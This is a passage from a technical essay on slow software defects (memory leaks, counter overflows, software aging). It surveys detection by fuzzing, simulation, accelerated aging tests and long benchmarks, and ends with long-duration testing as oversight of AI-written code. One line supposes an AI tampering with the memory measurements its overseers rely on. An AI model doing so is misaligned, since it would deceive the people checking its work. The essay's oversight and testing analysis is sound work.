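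Saioc, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Partial Deadlock Detection and Recovery via Garbage Collection*, tested the method in a tool called Golf. Golf found 94% of the leaks in a set of small test programs, and 180 of 357 known leaks when they ran the test suites of 3,111 Uber packages. In one live service, it found 252 leaked goroutines in 24 hours, all caused by three programming errors.

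Go 1.27 includes this kind of detection as a standard profile, according to its release notes (Go, 2026). In Saioc's example, the profile lists 116 leaked goroutines, all blocked on the line that sends the result. Giving the channel a buffer with room for one result per item fixes the leak.

The method still misses a leak if the program can reach the channel through a global variable, for the same reason that a garbage collector keeps an old entry in a global dictionary. It also ignores goroutines that are waiting for a file or a network reply. A leaked goroutine stays leaked for as long as the program runs, so Saioc suggests that profiling about every four hours would find almost everything that more frequent profiling would.

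### Silent errors in model training

Training a large AI model also takes a long time, and a fault in the training code can spoil the model without stopping the program. Engineers usually monitor the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, but *TTrace* (2025) warns that a faulty training program can produce much the same loss curve as a correct one.

TrainCheck (2025) checks new training runs against rules instead of examining their curves. According to *torchtest2* (2026), it infers these rules from the function calls and variable values it records in healthy runs. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Most of the 20 errors were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks rather than in the model's own code.

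Checking a running program against rules can expose a slowly accumulating fault early. One plausible rule is that when several processors hold copies of the same weights (the numbers a model learns), the copies should match. If a bug makes two copies drift apart by one part in a million per step, the loss might look normal for days, but after 100,000 steps the copies would differ by about 10%. A check that the copies are identical would fail at the first step.

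Training often uses low-precision arithmetic, in which ordinary rounding errors can be large enough to hide the effect of a bug. TTrace therefore calculates how much rounding error to expect before it flags a difference. Rules inferred from old runs might also raise false alarms when engineers deliberately change how training works, and detecting 18 of 20 known errors doesn't measure how often they would.

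The same idea could help with ordinary software. A monitor could check that the number of open database connections returns to its starting value whenever a service is idle. The leak in `monthly_report` would break that rule the first time someone requested a month without sales.

### Coding agents that read logs and profiles

Coding agents can use this kind of evidence too. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, which produced about 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to. People's time to check the product became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex more ways to check it.

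Codex gets its own copy of the running app for each task, with logs, performance measurements and traces, which record how long each step of a request takes. It can query these records, change the code, restart the app and repeat the workload. The team could then ask it to meet time limits, such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds.

A memory budget could work the same way, but this arrangement is less suited to defects that take a long time to appear. Codex restarts the app after a fix, and the copy and its records disappear when the task ends. Some of Codex's tasks take more than six hours, but the app may run for only a few minutes at a time.

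At Meta, agents propose fixes for regressions that have already appeared in live services. According to Meta (2026), once FBDetect has traced a regression to a pull request, an agent looks up the affected functions and changed lines, draws on written advice from experienced engineers, and sends a proposed fix to the developer who made the original change. Previously, developers either reverted the change or ignored the regression. Meta reports that automated diagnosis can cut about 10 hours of investigation to 30 minutes.

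Neither company's account includes a test on leaks or the share of cases in which agents found the right cause. The closest measurement is Zhang and colleagues' experiment on slow microservices, in which agents did better with a tool for timing requests. A leak could be easier for an agent to diagnose, because the references in a heap snapshot lead directly to whatever is keeping an object in memory, but the agent also has to decide whether the program still needs the object, which could make it harder.

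An agent can also find the right cause and choose a poor remedy. Meta, for example, advises its agents to store a function's results so the program doesn't have to recalculate them. Without a limit on the stored results, this would replace a slow function with one whose stored data can keep growing. Meta also advises them to reduce logging overhead by recording only a sample of events, which could leave less evidence for the next investigation.

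### Gradual rollout

Many teams first release a new version to a few servers and compare them with the rest. A new version that leaks memory can at first appear to use less than a healthy old one, because it has just started, while the old one's memory use may have been growing for days. To make the comparison fair, the team can restart some of the old-version servers when it releases the new version.

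The rollout also has to last long enough. Using more servers can reveal a steady leak sooner, but it does not make a counter overflow any sooner.

### Restarting on purpose

In 1995, Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed "software rejuvenation", which means restarting a program at a convenient time before it fails. The service in the opening example runs out of memory every 22 hours. If each crash causes a 30-minute outage, users lose about 32 minutes of service a day. Restarting the service every 12 hours, with one minute of downtime each time, would reduce that to two minutes. With several servers, a team can restart one at a time and avoid any interruption.

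Restarting helps only if the risk of failure rises with running time. If a rare input crashes the program with the same small probability every hour, a freshly started copy is just as likely to crash in the next hour as an old one. Restarting also won't clear files that the program left on disk.

A fixed restart schedule can fail when the load changes. At ten times the load, the same service would run out of memory long before its 12-hour restart was due. It is safer to restart whenever memory use reaches a set level, such as 3 GB.

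The Boeing 787 directive is a good example of restarting as a temporary remedy, because Boeing knew the cause and when the failure would occur, and corrected software followed. Restarts would also have worked for the Patriot if its crews had known how often to restart it.

Restarts are a problem for oversight when they hide a defect nobody knows about. Saioc, Lee and colleagues show this in a live Uber service. On weekdays, frequent deployments restarted the service and unintentionally kept the number of blocked goroutines low. On weekends and holidays, the number climbed into the tens of thousands. Coding agents could make this more common. If they produce more changes and teams deploy more often, leaks will have less time to build up between restarts, and may go unnoticed until a holiday or a pause in releases.

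Hidden leaks also add up. If a leak would use up a service's memory in ten days, weekly restarts prevent a crash. A second leak of the same size would cut the time to five days, and the service would crash before the next restart. The team would probably blame the latest change, although the earlier one leaked just as much.

Automatic repair carries the same risk. Golf can shut down leaked goroutines and reclaim their memory, which keeps a service healthy but removes the symptom that would lead someone to fix the code. It is therefore important that Golf also reports each leak. The profile in Go 1.27 reports leaks but does not repair them.

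A team that keeps restarting a program can still track the defect by saving a heap snapshot before each restart and recording how long the program took to reach its memory limit. At 50 requests a second, the example service takes about 17 hours to reach 3 GB. If that falls to 8 hours under the same load, the program is leaking roughly twice as fast. The team could also exempt one server from routine restarts and deployments, so that at least one copy of the program runs long enough for slow defects to appear.

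## Fuzzing, simulation and other ways to compress time

A slow defect will eventually show up on a server that nobody restarts, but by then many users may be running the same version. Testers can sometimes trigger the failure sooner by sending the program inputs much faster than users would, running it against a simulated clock, or putting it under stress so that it degrades faster.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

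Most modern fuzzers choose their next inputs by watching which parts of the code the earlier ones reached. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzer, describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. Pick an input from the corpus, a collection that may start with a few sample files or with nothing.
2. Change the input at random, for example by flipping a bit or inserting some bytes.
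3. Run the program on the new input and record which branches of the code it reaches.
4. If it reaches code that no earlier input reached, add it to the corpus. Otherwise, discard it.
5. If the program crashes or exceeds a limit on time or memory, save the input for a programmer to examine.

The manual's example is a program that crashes only when its input begins with "HI!". Random guessing would take about 16.8 million attempts on average to produce those three bytes. But each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps an input that begins with "H" and builds on it, guessing one byte at a time out of 256 possible values.

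### Why ordinary fuzzing misses slow defects

Fuzzing often goes on for a long time. *SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that 56% included at least one experiment that ran for 24 hours. But each copy of the program being tested may run for only a fraction of a second. *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors* (2022) notes that most of the literature assumes "fork mode", in which the fuzzer starts a fresh process for every input, so a leak can't build up from one input to the next.

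The fuzzer AFL++ can reuse one process for many inputs, which is often 10 to 20 times faster. AFL++'s *llvm_mode persistent mode* suggests restarting the process after about 1,000 inputs because this "minimizes the impact of memory leaks". A leak of 1 KB per input would then reach only about 1 MB before each restart.

Testers also have to reset the program's state between inputs. AFL++'s *best practices* describes a target as "bad for fuzzing" if it keeps internal state. Like the cleanup between ordinary tests, a reset makes crashes easier to reproduce but clears the state in which slow defects build up.

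libFuzzer normally keeps one process running and reports a failure if its memory use exceeds 2,048 MB. A leak of 1 KB per input would get there after about two million inputs, or in under six minutes at 6,000 inputs a second. Unfortunately, the fuzzer would save whichever input happened to be running at the time, and that input would look harmless on its own.

Short inputs hide defects that depend on scale. Without sample files, libFuzzer generates inputs of at most 4,096 bytes and tries small ones first. If a program treated each byte as a record and compared every record with every other, the largest input would need 8.4 million comparisons. At ten million comparisons a second, that would finish well within libFuzzer's default time limit of 20 minutes.

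### Fuzzing for leaks and slow inputs

If programmers compile the target with LeakSanitizer, the leak detector that the Bun team used, libFuzzer checks for leaks as it runs. LeakSanitizer reports even a single unreachable block of memory, so the leak does not have to build up. But the fuzzer still has to trigger the leak, and 9.8 billion test cases failed to trigger the one in OpenSSL. LeakSanitizer also does not report most unbounded state.

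To find slow inputs, a fuzzer needs a different rule for which inputs to keep. Coverage-guided fuzzers count roughly how often each branch runs, but they typically group all large counts together. An input that repeats a loop 100,000 times then looks the same as one that repeats it 200 times, so a fuzzer that already has the second input discards the first.

Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues (2017) built SlowFuzz by modifying libFuzzer to keep the inputs that make a program execute the most instructions. Their example is a simple version of quicksort that is slowest when the list is already in order. Sorting 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 brings the list closer to sorted order and raises the count to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list and changes it again. It eventually reaches a fully sorted list without any information about how sorting works.

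On 64-byte inputs, SlowFuzz made this quicksort execute 5 times as many instructions as on the fastest input it had tried, and made insertion sort, a slower algorithm, execute 42 times as many. It slowed Apple's quicksort by a factor of 3.3, while ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing never slowed any of the four real-world quicksorts by more than 5%. On the compression program bzip2, SlowFuzz made little progress for an hour, then found 250-byte files that took about 0.2 seconds to decompress instead of 0.0006.

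SlowFuzz also generated search patterns that can take exponential time to match. One was `(b+)+c`, which matches one or more groups of one or more b's, followed by a c. Given 30 b's and no c, a simple matcher may try all 2^29 (about 537 million) ways of dividing the b's into groups before it reports no match.

The total number of instructions executed can be a misleading guide when searching for slow inputs, because the search may have to pass through faster inputs to reach a very slow one. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that counts words by storing them in numbered slots. If several words share a slot, the program has to check them one by one.

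Changing "brown fox" to "brown_fox" turns two words into one, so the program does less work overall and SlowFuzz would discard the change. But "brown_fox" shares a slot with "dog", which is the first step toward an input where hundreds of words share one slot. PerfFuzz keeps the change because it saves any input that sets a new record for how often some branch runs. On real programs, PerfFuzz's inputs ran the busiest branch 5 to 69 times as often as SlowFuzz's did.

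*MemLock* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to memory. Suppose a program reads a length from an image file and reserves that much memory. A file with a length of 10,000 runs the same code as one with a length of 100, so an ordinary fuzzer discards it, but MemLock keeps the file because it uses more memory. Wen and colleagues report that MemLock found 17.9% more vulnerabilities than the next best fuzzer.

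That advantage is doubtful. *SoK* reran some of the experiments and reproduced MemLock's claimed crashes in one program only after lowering that program's stack limit (the memory available for nested function calls), a change the original paper had not mentioned. On three programs where *SoK* traced crashes to the underlying bugs, the older fuzzer AFL found four bugs and MemLock found three.

SlowFuzz, PerfFuzz and MemLock search for a single input that uses an unusual amount of time or memory, so they suit defects that depend on scale. They help little with a leak of 1 KB on every request, because every input gets the same score and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

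The inputs these fuzzers generate are also short. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) avoided this limit by searching for small programs that generate inputs. One such program starts with a list containing a single 0 and keeps appending a copy of the last item. A tester can use it to make lists of any length and measure how fast the running time grows as the list gets longer.

Even when a fuzzer finds a leak, maintainers may not fix it. *SoK* found that they tend to ignore leaks in programs that run briefly, such as assemblers. This is reasonable unless a server that runs for months calls the same code.

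### Checking a long sequence of operations

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. To look for slow defects, the tool can generate a long sequence of operations on one running program and check a rule about memory use. The following check tests a cache that should hold at most 1 MB.

```
def check_cache(seed):
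    rng = Random(seed)
    cache = Cache(max_bytes=1_000_000)
    random_operations(cache, rng, 10_000)    # warm up
    cache.clear()
    start = memory_in_use()

    for batch in range(100):
        random_operations(cache, rng, 10_000)
        assert memory_in_use() < start + 2_000_000

    cache.clear()
    assert memory_in_use() < start + 100_000
```

`random_operations` stores, reads and deletes entries in a random order and sometimes interrupts an operation halfway. `memory_in_use` forces a garbage collection before measuring. After the warm-up, the check performs a million operations.

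The first assertion fails if the cache ignores its limit. The last one checks that memory returns to its starting level after the cache is cleared, so it catches anything that clearing leaves behind, such as an event listener for each deleted entry. If one operation in 5,000 leaves 1 KB behind, the million operations leave about 200 KB and the check fails. This check might miss a cache that ignores its limit, because clearing an oversized cache still empties it.

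The test operations have to keep using new keys, or even an unlimited cache would soon stop growing. Some entries should also be very large, to catch a cache that limits the number of entries but not their total size.

The seed determines every random choice, so a programmer can rerun a failing sequence. For programs that have to keep state, such as network software, AFL++ can similarly record the inputs a process received and replay them.

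### Models that write properties and stressing inputs

People seldom write checks like this one, but AI models can write them. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Code, that looks for bugs in Python software. The agent reads a function's code and documentation, works out properties the function should have, and turns them into tests for Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool. If a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or misunderstood the function. It also checks that passing tests are meaningful.

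*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) evaluated this approach on ten programs in five domains. The researchers filed 180 bug reports from one agent's tests, and maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs. Another 44 described bugs that other people had reported independently, so the agent was finding faults that people also run into. On compilers, the agent found 4 crashes, while two specialized fuzzers found 23 and 4. None of these crashes overlapped, which is a good reason to use both methods.

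For 78% of the tests, the documentation stated the rule being checked. This could be a problem for slow defects, because documentation usually describes what a function returns and rarely specifies that memory will go back to its starting level. The study also found that even a documented rule can be hard to check if the program does not show the relevant behavior. An agent may therefore need explicit instructions to measure memory and a tool for doing so.

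Models can also help fuzzers find slow inputs. In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), the tool WEDGE gives a model a program, a fast input, a slow input and a profile of each run. The model writes conditions that could explain the slowness, such as a list having many distinct values. It also writes a routine for changing inputs without making them invalid. The fuzzer AFL++ then uses this routine to search for inputs that meet the conditions. AFL++'s usual random changes could produce mostly invalid inputs, which a program may reject before reaching the slow code.

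### Simulating months of operation

A defect that depends on the clock, such as an hourly job that leaks memory each time it runs, won't appear any sooner if the tester sends operations faster. Deterministic simulation makes these defects appear sooner too, by replacing the clock, network and disk with versions the tester controls. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on an Amazon database, credits the technique to an earlier database, FoundationDB.

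A typical simulator keeps a list of future events, such as a message arriving or a timer going off, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the next event and move the simulated clock to its time.
2. Run the program's response, which may add new events to the list.
3. Occasionally cause a fault, such as losing a message or making a disk write fail.
4. Check that the program still obeys its rules.

A simulator's clock skips the time between events. An hourly job runs 720 times in 30 days, so if each run takes 10 milliseconds, it simulates the month in about 7 seconds.

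A simulator still has to do the computing. At 50 requests a second, the leaking service from the opening example would handle about 130 million requests in 30 days. If the simulator processed 10,000 a second, it would need 3.6 hours to get through them. Advancing a counter 2^31 times, the probable limit in the Boeing 787, would take under four minutes at ten million steps a second.

Simulation also makes failures easy to reproduce. *Model-based Testing of Practical Distributed Systems in Actor Model* (2025) points out that a failure in a stress test on several real machines can be difficult to recreate. When a simulator processes events one at a time, their exact order is known, so a programmer can replay the failure as often as necessary.

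To get this benefit, programmers have to remove every source of unpredictability from the code, including the order in which threads run. The Aurora DSQL team did this and used simulation mainly to test how the database handles errors, since most bugs in complex distributed systems are in error-handling code. Simulation should also help find leaks that happen only after an error, like some of those in Claude Code and Bun. The team also injects faults into the deployed system under load, to check that it handles failures as it did in simulation.

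### Simulation of AI-written systems

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, used simulation to check two systems written by coding agents. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes both systems. One is redis-rust, a version of the data store Redis, and the other is Helix, a service that stores and delivers streams of messages. The agents changed Helix too often for people to rely on reading the code, so people instead defined the rules, strengthened the simulation, set performance targets and approved changes to the architecture.

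The team first aimed for 500 seeds per component, then ran 10 million across all components. Each simulated run took about 5 seconds, so the 10 million runs took about 19 months of machine time.

The simulation found a serious bug that could make Helix delete data from memory before saving it to disk. If the disk failed at that moment, Helix never retried the write and lost the data. The loss depended on the timing of the disk failure, so a unit test would probably have missed the bug. With the simulation's seed, an agent could replay the failure and trace it to the responsible line of code.

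When the team ran redis-rust and Redis on the same workload in a staging environment, redis-rust used eight times as much memory. This was partly because it reserved 4 MB of buffers at startup, a choice that suited a small benchmark. Once the agent could see the measurements, it cut memory use by 87% within minutes, to about the same level as Redis.

This was a constant excess rather than a leak, but the simulation could miss a leak for the same reason. The rules that Keles and colleagues list cover correctness, for example that readers can get every message Helix has acknowledged, and none limits memory. They also don't state how much simulated time each run covered, so the runs may have been too short to reveal a leak.

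A team could add the memory assertions from the cache check to a 30-day simulation. This would catch leaks in the program's own code but miss any in the real network and disk software that the simulation replaces. The measurement would also have to exclude the simulator's own records, because they grow too.

### Accelerated aging tests

Hardware engineers often test parts under extra heat or voltage and use the results to estimate how long the parts would last under normal conditions. *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure* (Matias, Trivedi and Maciel, 2010) adapts this method to software that ages.

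*Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems* (Trivedi, 2021) describes an experiment on an old version of the Apache web server that leaked memory when it generated pages. Larger pages made the leak worse. The researchers counted a server process as failed when its memory use passed 100 MB. They did seven runs at each of three page sizes, all larger than the normal 200 KB. The processes typically lasted about 9,300 requests at the smallest of the three sizes, 3,800 at the middle one and 2,300 at the largest.

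The researchers then fitted a curve called an inverse power law, in which the typical life at page size s is

life = 1 / (v × s^w),

where v and w are constants estimated from the data. They found that w was 2.03, so doubling the page size cuts the life of a process to about a quarter. For normal pages, the model predicted an average life of about 36,500 requests. When the researchers tested normal pages, the average was about 34,400, so the prediction was only 6% too high. The accelerated runs took 105,600 requests in total, about a seventh of what 21 runs at the normal page size would have needed.

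Measuring the degradation itself can be much faster than waiting for failures. In *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010) did this for a web server and cut the experiment time by a factor of about 685.

Accelerated tests assume that stress shortens the system's life, as Matias and Trivedi (2011) state in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*. To extrapolate, the tester must also assume that the same relationship between stress and lifetime holds down to normal load.

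Suppose a service has 4 GB of memory and leaks 1 KB per request, and a background timer leaks another 20 MB an hour regardless of load. A tester wants to know how long the service will last at one request a second, but tests it at much higher rates.

| Requests a second | Memory growth per hour | Time to fill 4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,620 MB | 1.1 hours |
| 500 | 1,820 MB | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | 23.6 MB | 7 days |

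An inverse power law fitted to the first two rows predicts that the service will last about 44 days at one request a second, but it lasts 7. The prediction fails because the timer causes only about 1% of the memory growth in the fast tests but 85% in normal use. A third test at 10 requests a second would reveal the problem, because memory would grow by 56 MB an hour and the requests cause only 36 MB of that.

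Heavy stress can also cause a different failure first, such as a queue for a lock, which reveals little about aging. And the tester has to know what to increase. The Apache researchers already knew that their server leaked and that page size affected the leak. Zhao, Jin and colleagues used the rate of memory consumption itself as the stress in an experiment on a simulated online bookstore. These tests are therefore better at estimating when a known kind of aging will cause a failure than at discovering new kinds of aging.

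Varying the load would be useful in studies of AI-written code. In 2025, Santos and colleagues cited accelerated degradation tests but ran each service for 50 hours at a single load. Shorter runs at two or three request rates could have shown whether memory use grew with the number of requests or with elapsed time.

### Which method finds which defect

The table compares these methods with static leak checkers and monitoring in live use. The entries for long sequences and simulations are based on the assumption that these tests include a memory limit, since without one they would not report leaks or unbounded state.

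| Defect | Static leak checker | Fuzzing | Long sequences | Simulation | Accelerated aging test | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak on every request | Often | With a leak detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leak after a rare error | Often | If an input triggers the error | If the sequence includes the error | If it injects the error | Rarely | If the error recurs often enough |
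| Unbounded state | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes | If the load keeps adding new data | Yes |
| Growth with elapsed time | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fragmented memory | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Counter overflow | No | Rarely | If the count starts near its limit | If the run is long enough | If stress speeds up the count | Usually only after it fails |
| Rounding drift | No | Rarely | With an exact result to compare | With an exact result to compare | Rarely | If someone measures the error |
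| Slow algorithm | No | If guided by instruction counts | If the data grows large | Rarely | If the stress is more data | Yes |
| Lock contention | No | No | No | Rarely | If the stress is more traffic | Yes |

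## Long-duration evaluation as scalable oversight

Researchers have published many "long-horizon" coding benchmarks since 2025, but the term nearly always describes how long an agent works on code. Whether a slow defect appears depends on how long the finished program runs. An agent might spend 60 hours writing a command-line tool that finishes in a second.

Two other measures sound similar to long-duration evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can do, not how long an agent runs (*The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026). *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) is about agents that themselves get worse over time, for example by losing details when they condense months of project notes.

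### Benchmarks of long development

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program and then extend their own code as new requirements arrive. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the release notes for a Python project's next version and asks them to produce that version. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to 20 rounds to bring a project up to a version that is, on average, 233 days newer.

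Two newer benchmarks set larger jobs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two to ten hours for projects such as porting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, to Rust. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps and totaling 10 to 60 hours.

| Benchmark | Best result | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | 16.3% of checkpoints | Hidden tests, including those from earlier checkpoints |
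| SWE-EVO | 39.6% of tasks | An average of 874 tests per task |
| SWE-CI | Over 50% of tasks with nothing broken along the way | The project's unit tests |
| SWE-Marathon | Under 30% of attempts | Tests, matching outputs, speed, audits and user interface |
| Multi-step SWE | 18.5% of attempts | Official test suites, matching outputs and speed |

The SlopCodeBench figure is for GPT-6 Astra on Snorkel AI's November 2026 leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. For SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues give 25% as the best result in their text, but their results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6%. GLM-4.7 scored 4.2% in a different agent program.

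None of these benchmarks leaves the finished program running for days to see whether it degrades. SWE-CI stops each test run after an hour. SWE-Marathon comes closest, with three crash tests for a chat program. The microservice benchmark from Zhang and colleagues puts a whole system under load but measures it after a 90-second warm-up, so it tests scale rather than running time. *EvoWeb* (2026) compares nine benchmarks by kind of request, number of turns and scoring method, but not by running time. Santos and colleagues complained in August that researchers usually evaluate generated systems shortly after generation. Their 48-hour experiments are the closest to an execution benchmark, but they had no pass mark.

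Long development might still make slow defects more likely. In SlopCodeBench, the average number of complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7 as agents extended their code. A complex function has many paths, and each is another chance to return without cleaning up, as `monthly_report` did. The share of complexity concentrated in such functions rose in 77% of agents' projects, compared with 53% of the 473 human-written ones that Orlanski and colleagues examined. However, this share had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the next checkpoint passed its tests, and the researchers did not check whether the more complex programs leaked.

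At least seven of the 36 problems require a server, including one that runs users' commands and keeps caches, job queues and persistent environments. If a small machine costs 10 cents an hour, running all seven servers for 48 hours to check for defects that surface late would cost about $34, compared with about $760 for having GPT-6 Astra write the code for all 196 checkpoints.

### Designing an execution benchmark

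An execution benchmark would need a load that resembles real use. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for testing services that AI agents provide, recommends separately raising the total number of requests, the number arriving at once and the duration of heavy load. This would help distinguish leaks that depend on requests from leaks that depend on elapsed time. The load should keep supplying new values, as real users do. It should also include errors, interrupted answers and dropped connections, which triggered several of the leaks in Claude Code and Bun.

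Each task needs a resource budget, such as "under 500 MB after 48 hours at 50 requests a second". Human-written programs for the same task can show what is achievable. Those programs may also leak, so the benchmark's designers would need to run them for longer than the test and fix any problems they find. Zhang and colleagues had three engineers inspect their seven applications before adding any faults, and the engineers fixed 15 existing performance problems.

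These repaired programs would be a poor guide to whether AI-written code ages worse than human code. For that comparison, the benchmark also needs ordinary human programs with their faults left in, run under the same load.

Each model should write several programs per task, because a single program may be clean by chance. If 30% of a model's programs leak, one program has a 70% chance of being clean. The chance that all are clean falls to 17% with five programs and 3% with ten. Results from long development also vary widely between attempts. In Multi-step SWE, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries.

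Suppose the benchmark has 20 tasks and tests five models, each writing five programs per task. That makes 500 runs of 48 hours, or 24,000 machine-hours. At 10 cents an hour, the runs would cost $2,400, plus the cost of generating the programs. Designing realistic loads and checking the reference programs would probably cost far more than the machines.

### Planting defects to test the overseer

The benchmark described so far measures the programs, but it could also measure how well an overseer (a person, a monitoring tool or an AI model) detects slow defects. To do this, its designers would plant defects in working programs and record each one's onset, the time when it starts to do damage.

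| Program | Onset |
|---|---|
| Leaks 1 KB on every request | First request |
| Leaks a buffer when a server reconnects | Hour 3, when the test cuts the connection |
| Leaves a process behind after a nightly job | Hour 24 |
| Has a counter that overflows | Hour 40 |
| Has a healthy cache that levels off after 30 hours | Never |

The healthy cache measures false alarms. Without programs like this, an overseer could get a perfect score by reporting every program as faulty.

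Recording when each defect first appears distinguishes two kinds of miss. An overseer who watches for 24 hours can't see a counter overflow at hour 40, so that miss means the run was too short. If the same overseer misses a leak that occurs on every request, the evidence was there and the overseer failed to recognize it.

The benchmark needs a fair number of defects to measure detection rates precisely. If an overseer catches 45 out of 60, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Some of the leaks should also be very slow. With 50 MB of noise and readings as strongly correlated as those Cotroneo and Cukic measured, a steady leak must reach about 0.8 MB an hour for a 48-hour run to have an even chance of revealing it.

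Planted defects might also be too artificial. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by mixing 12 of their planted slowdowns with 12 real ones and asking reviewers to tell them apart. The reviewers were right 47.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With only 24 cases, the test could have missed a modest difference, but a benchmark of slow defects could use the same check.

### The cost of running every change for two days

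A company could also run its own code this way before releasing it. If it merges 1,000 changes a day and runs each on a separate machine for 48 hours, it needs 2,000 machines running constantly.

At 10 cents an hour, this comes to $4,800 a day, or $4.80 per change. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra's best run on SlopCodeBench cost $3.87 per checkpoint, according to Snorkel AI, so testing each change to a small service for two days could cost about as much as having an AI model write it. But if a realistic copy of the system needs 20 servers, the company would need 40,000 machines and spend $96 per change.

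Testing all of a day's changes together takes far fewer machines. The company would start one 48-hour run a day, which keeps two machines busy. If memory use grows, though, any of the 1,000 changes could be responsible.

The usual way to find the change that caused the leak is a binary search. The team tests the version halfway through the batch. If that version leaks, the change is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Each round halves the number of candidates, so ten rounds are enough to search up to 1,024 changes. At 48 hours each, ten rounds take 20 days, during which the company merges another 20,000 changes. The search can also fail, because if each round has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

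Testing several versions at once shortens the search. Nine evenly spaced versions divide the batch into ten parts, so each round cuts the number of suspect changes to a tenth.

| Versions tested at once | Rounds | Time | Machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 days | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 days | 54 |
| 31 | 2 | 4 days | 124 |
| 999 | 1 | 2 days | 1,998 |

With 31 machines, the team would have its answer in four days instead of 20, for about $250 in extra machine time.

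The search may not need 48-hour rounds. The first run has to be long because nobody knows what to look for. Once it has revealed a leak, a heap snapshot may show which type of object is piling up, and a short test can count those objects after 1,000 requests. Ten rounds of ten minutes would take under two hours. The 20-day search is the worst case, for example when growth depends on elapsed time or a leak's trigger is unknown.

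### Short checks on every change, long runs on batches

How well batching works depends on how many changes are faulty. If one change in 100 leaks, a batch of 1,000 will contain about ten leaks and will practically always fail. Smaller batches work better. Suppose the team runs n changes together and, if the batch fails, runs each change separately. If a share p of changes leak, the average number of long runs per change is

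1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The first term is each change's share of the batch run. The rest is the chance that the batch contains a leak, in which case every change in it needs its own run.

| Share of changes that leak | Best batch size | Long runs per 1,000 changes | Machines always busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 196 | 391 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |

Short checks can reduce the number of leaks that reach the batches. A ten-minute check on every change could include a static leak checker, 10,000 requests to one process with a limit on memory growth, and counters that start near their largest values. Checking 1,000 changes a day would take seven machines. If one change in 100 leaks and the short check catches nine leaks out of ten, one change in 1,000 carries a leak into the batches. The company then needs about 133 machines in total instead of 2,000, and it can trace a leak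 within four days.

The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, and a team could measure its own rate by planting defects. The formula also assumes that changes don't interact. One change might hide another's leak by reducing memory use elsewhere, or two changes might leak only in combination. In the second case, the batch would fail but each change would pass when run separately, so the team would have to search through combinations.

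Long runs produce some false alarms too. If the team treats a rise of three standard errors as a leak, about one healthy run in 740 will show such a rise by chance. With 1,000 long runs a day, that would be more than one false alarm a day, but with 63 a day it would be fewer than one a week.

### How measurement helps a weaker supervisor

In this example, people would have to investigate about one real alarm a day instead of reading 1,000 changes. They also wouldn't need to be better programmers than the AI that wrote the code. A person who couldn't find a leak in a million lines of code can see on a graph that memory use rose by 1.7 GB in 48 hours. Provided the AI can't tamper with the measurement, the result doesn't depend on the AI's account of its work.

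The Patriot missile system shows how this kind of oversight can work or fail. The Israeli crews detected the shifting range gate without knowing its cause, but the Army misjudged how long other crews ran the system.

Someone still has to choose the workload, the budget and the property to measure, and a bad choice can make the evaluation worthless. A supervisor who measured only response time would have missed the small memory leaks in the language model servers that Cotroneo and Cukic tested, and could miss a much larger leak until the server was nearly out of memory.

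Making these choices takes far less human attention than reviewing the code, because one workload and one budget can be reused for thousands of changes. Some of the choices also depend on facts that are not in the code but that people are well placed to supply, such as how long operators will leave the system running and how much memory their servers have.

### The case for letting AI choose the tests

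A large company may have thousands of services, and writing a realistic workload for each would take a lot of work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. Part of its evidence is that the top scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That is weak evidence about slow defects, because an agent solves a SWE-bench task by passing the project's tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly warns that a high benchmark score does not certify software as ready for release.

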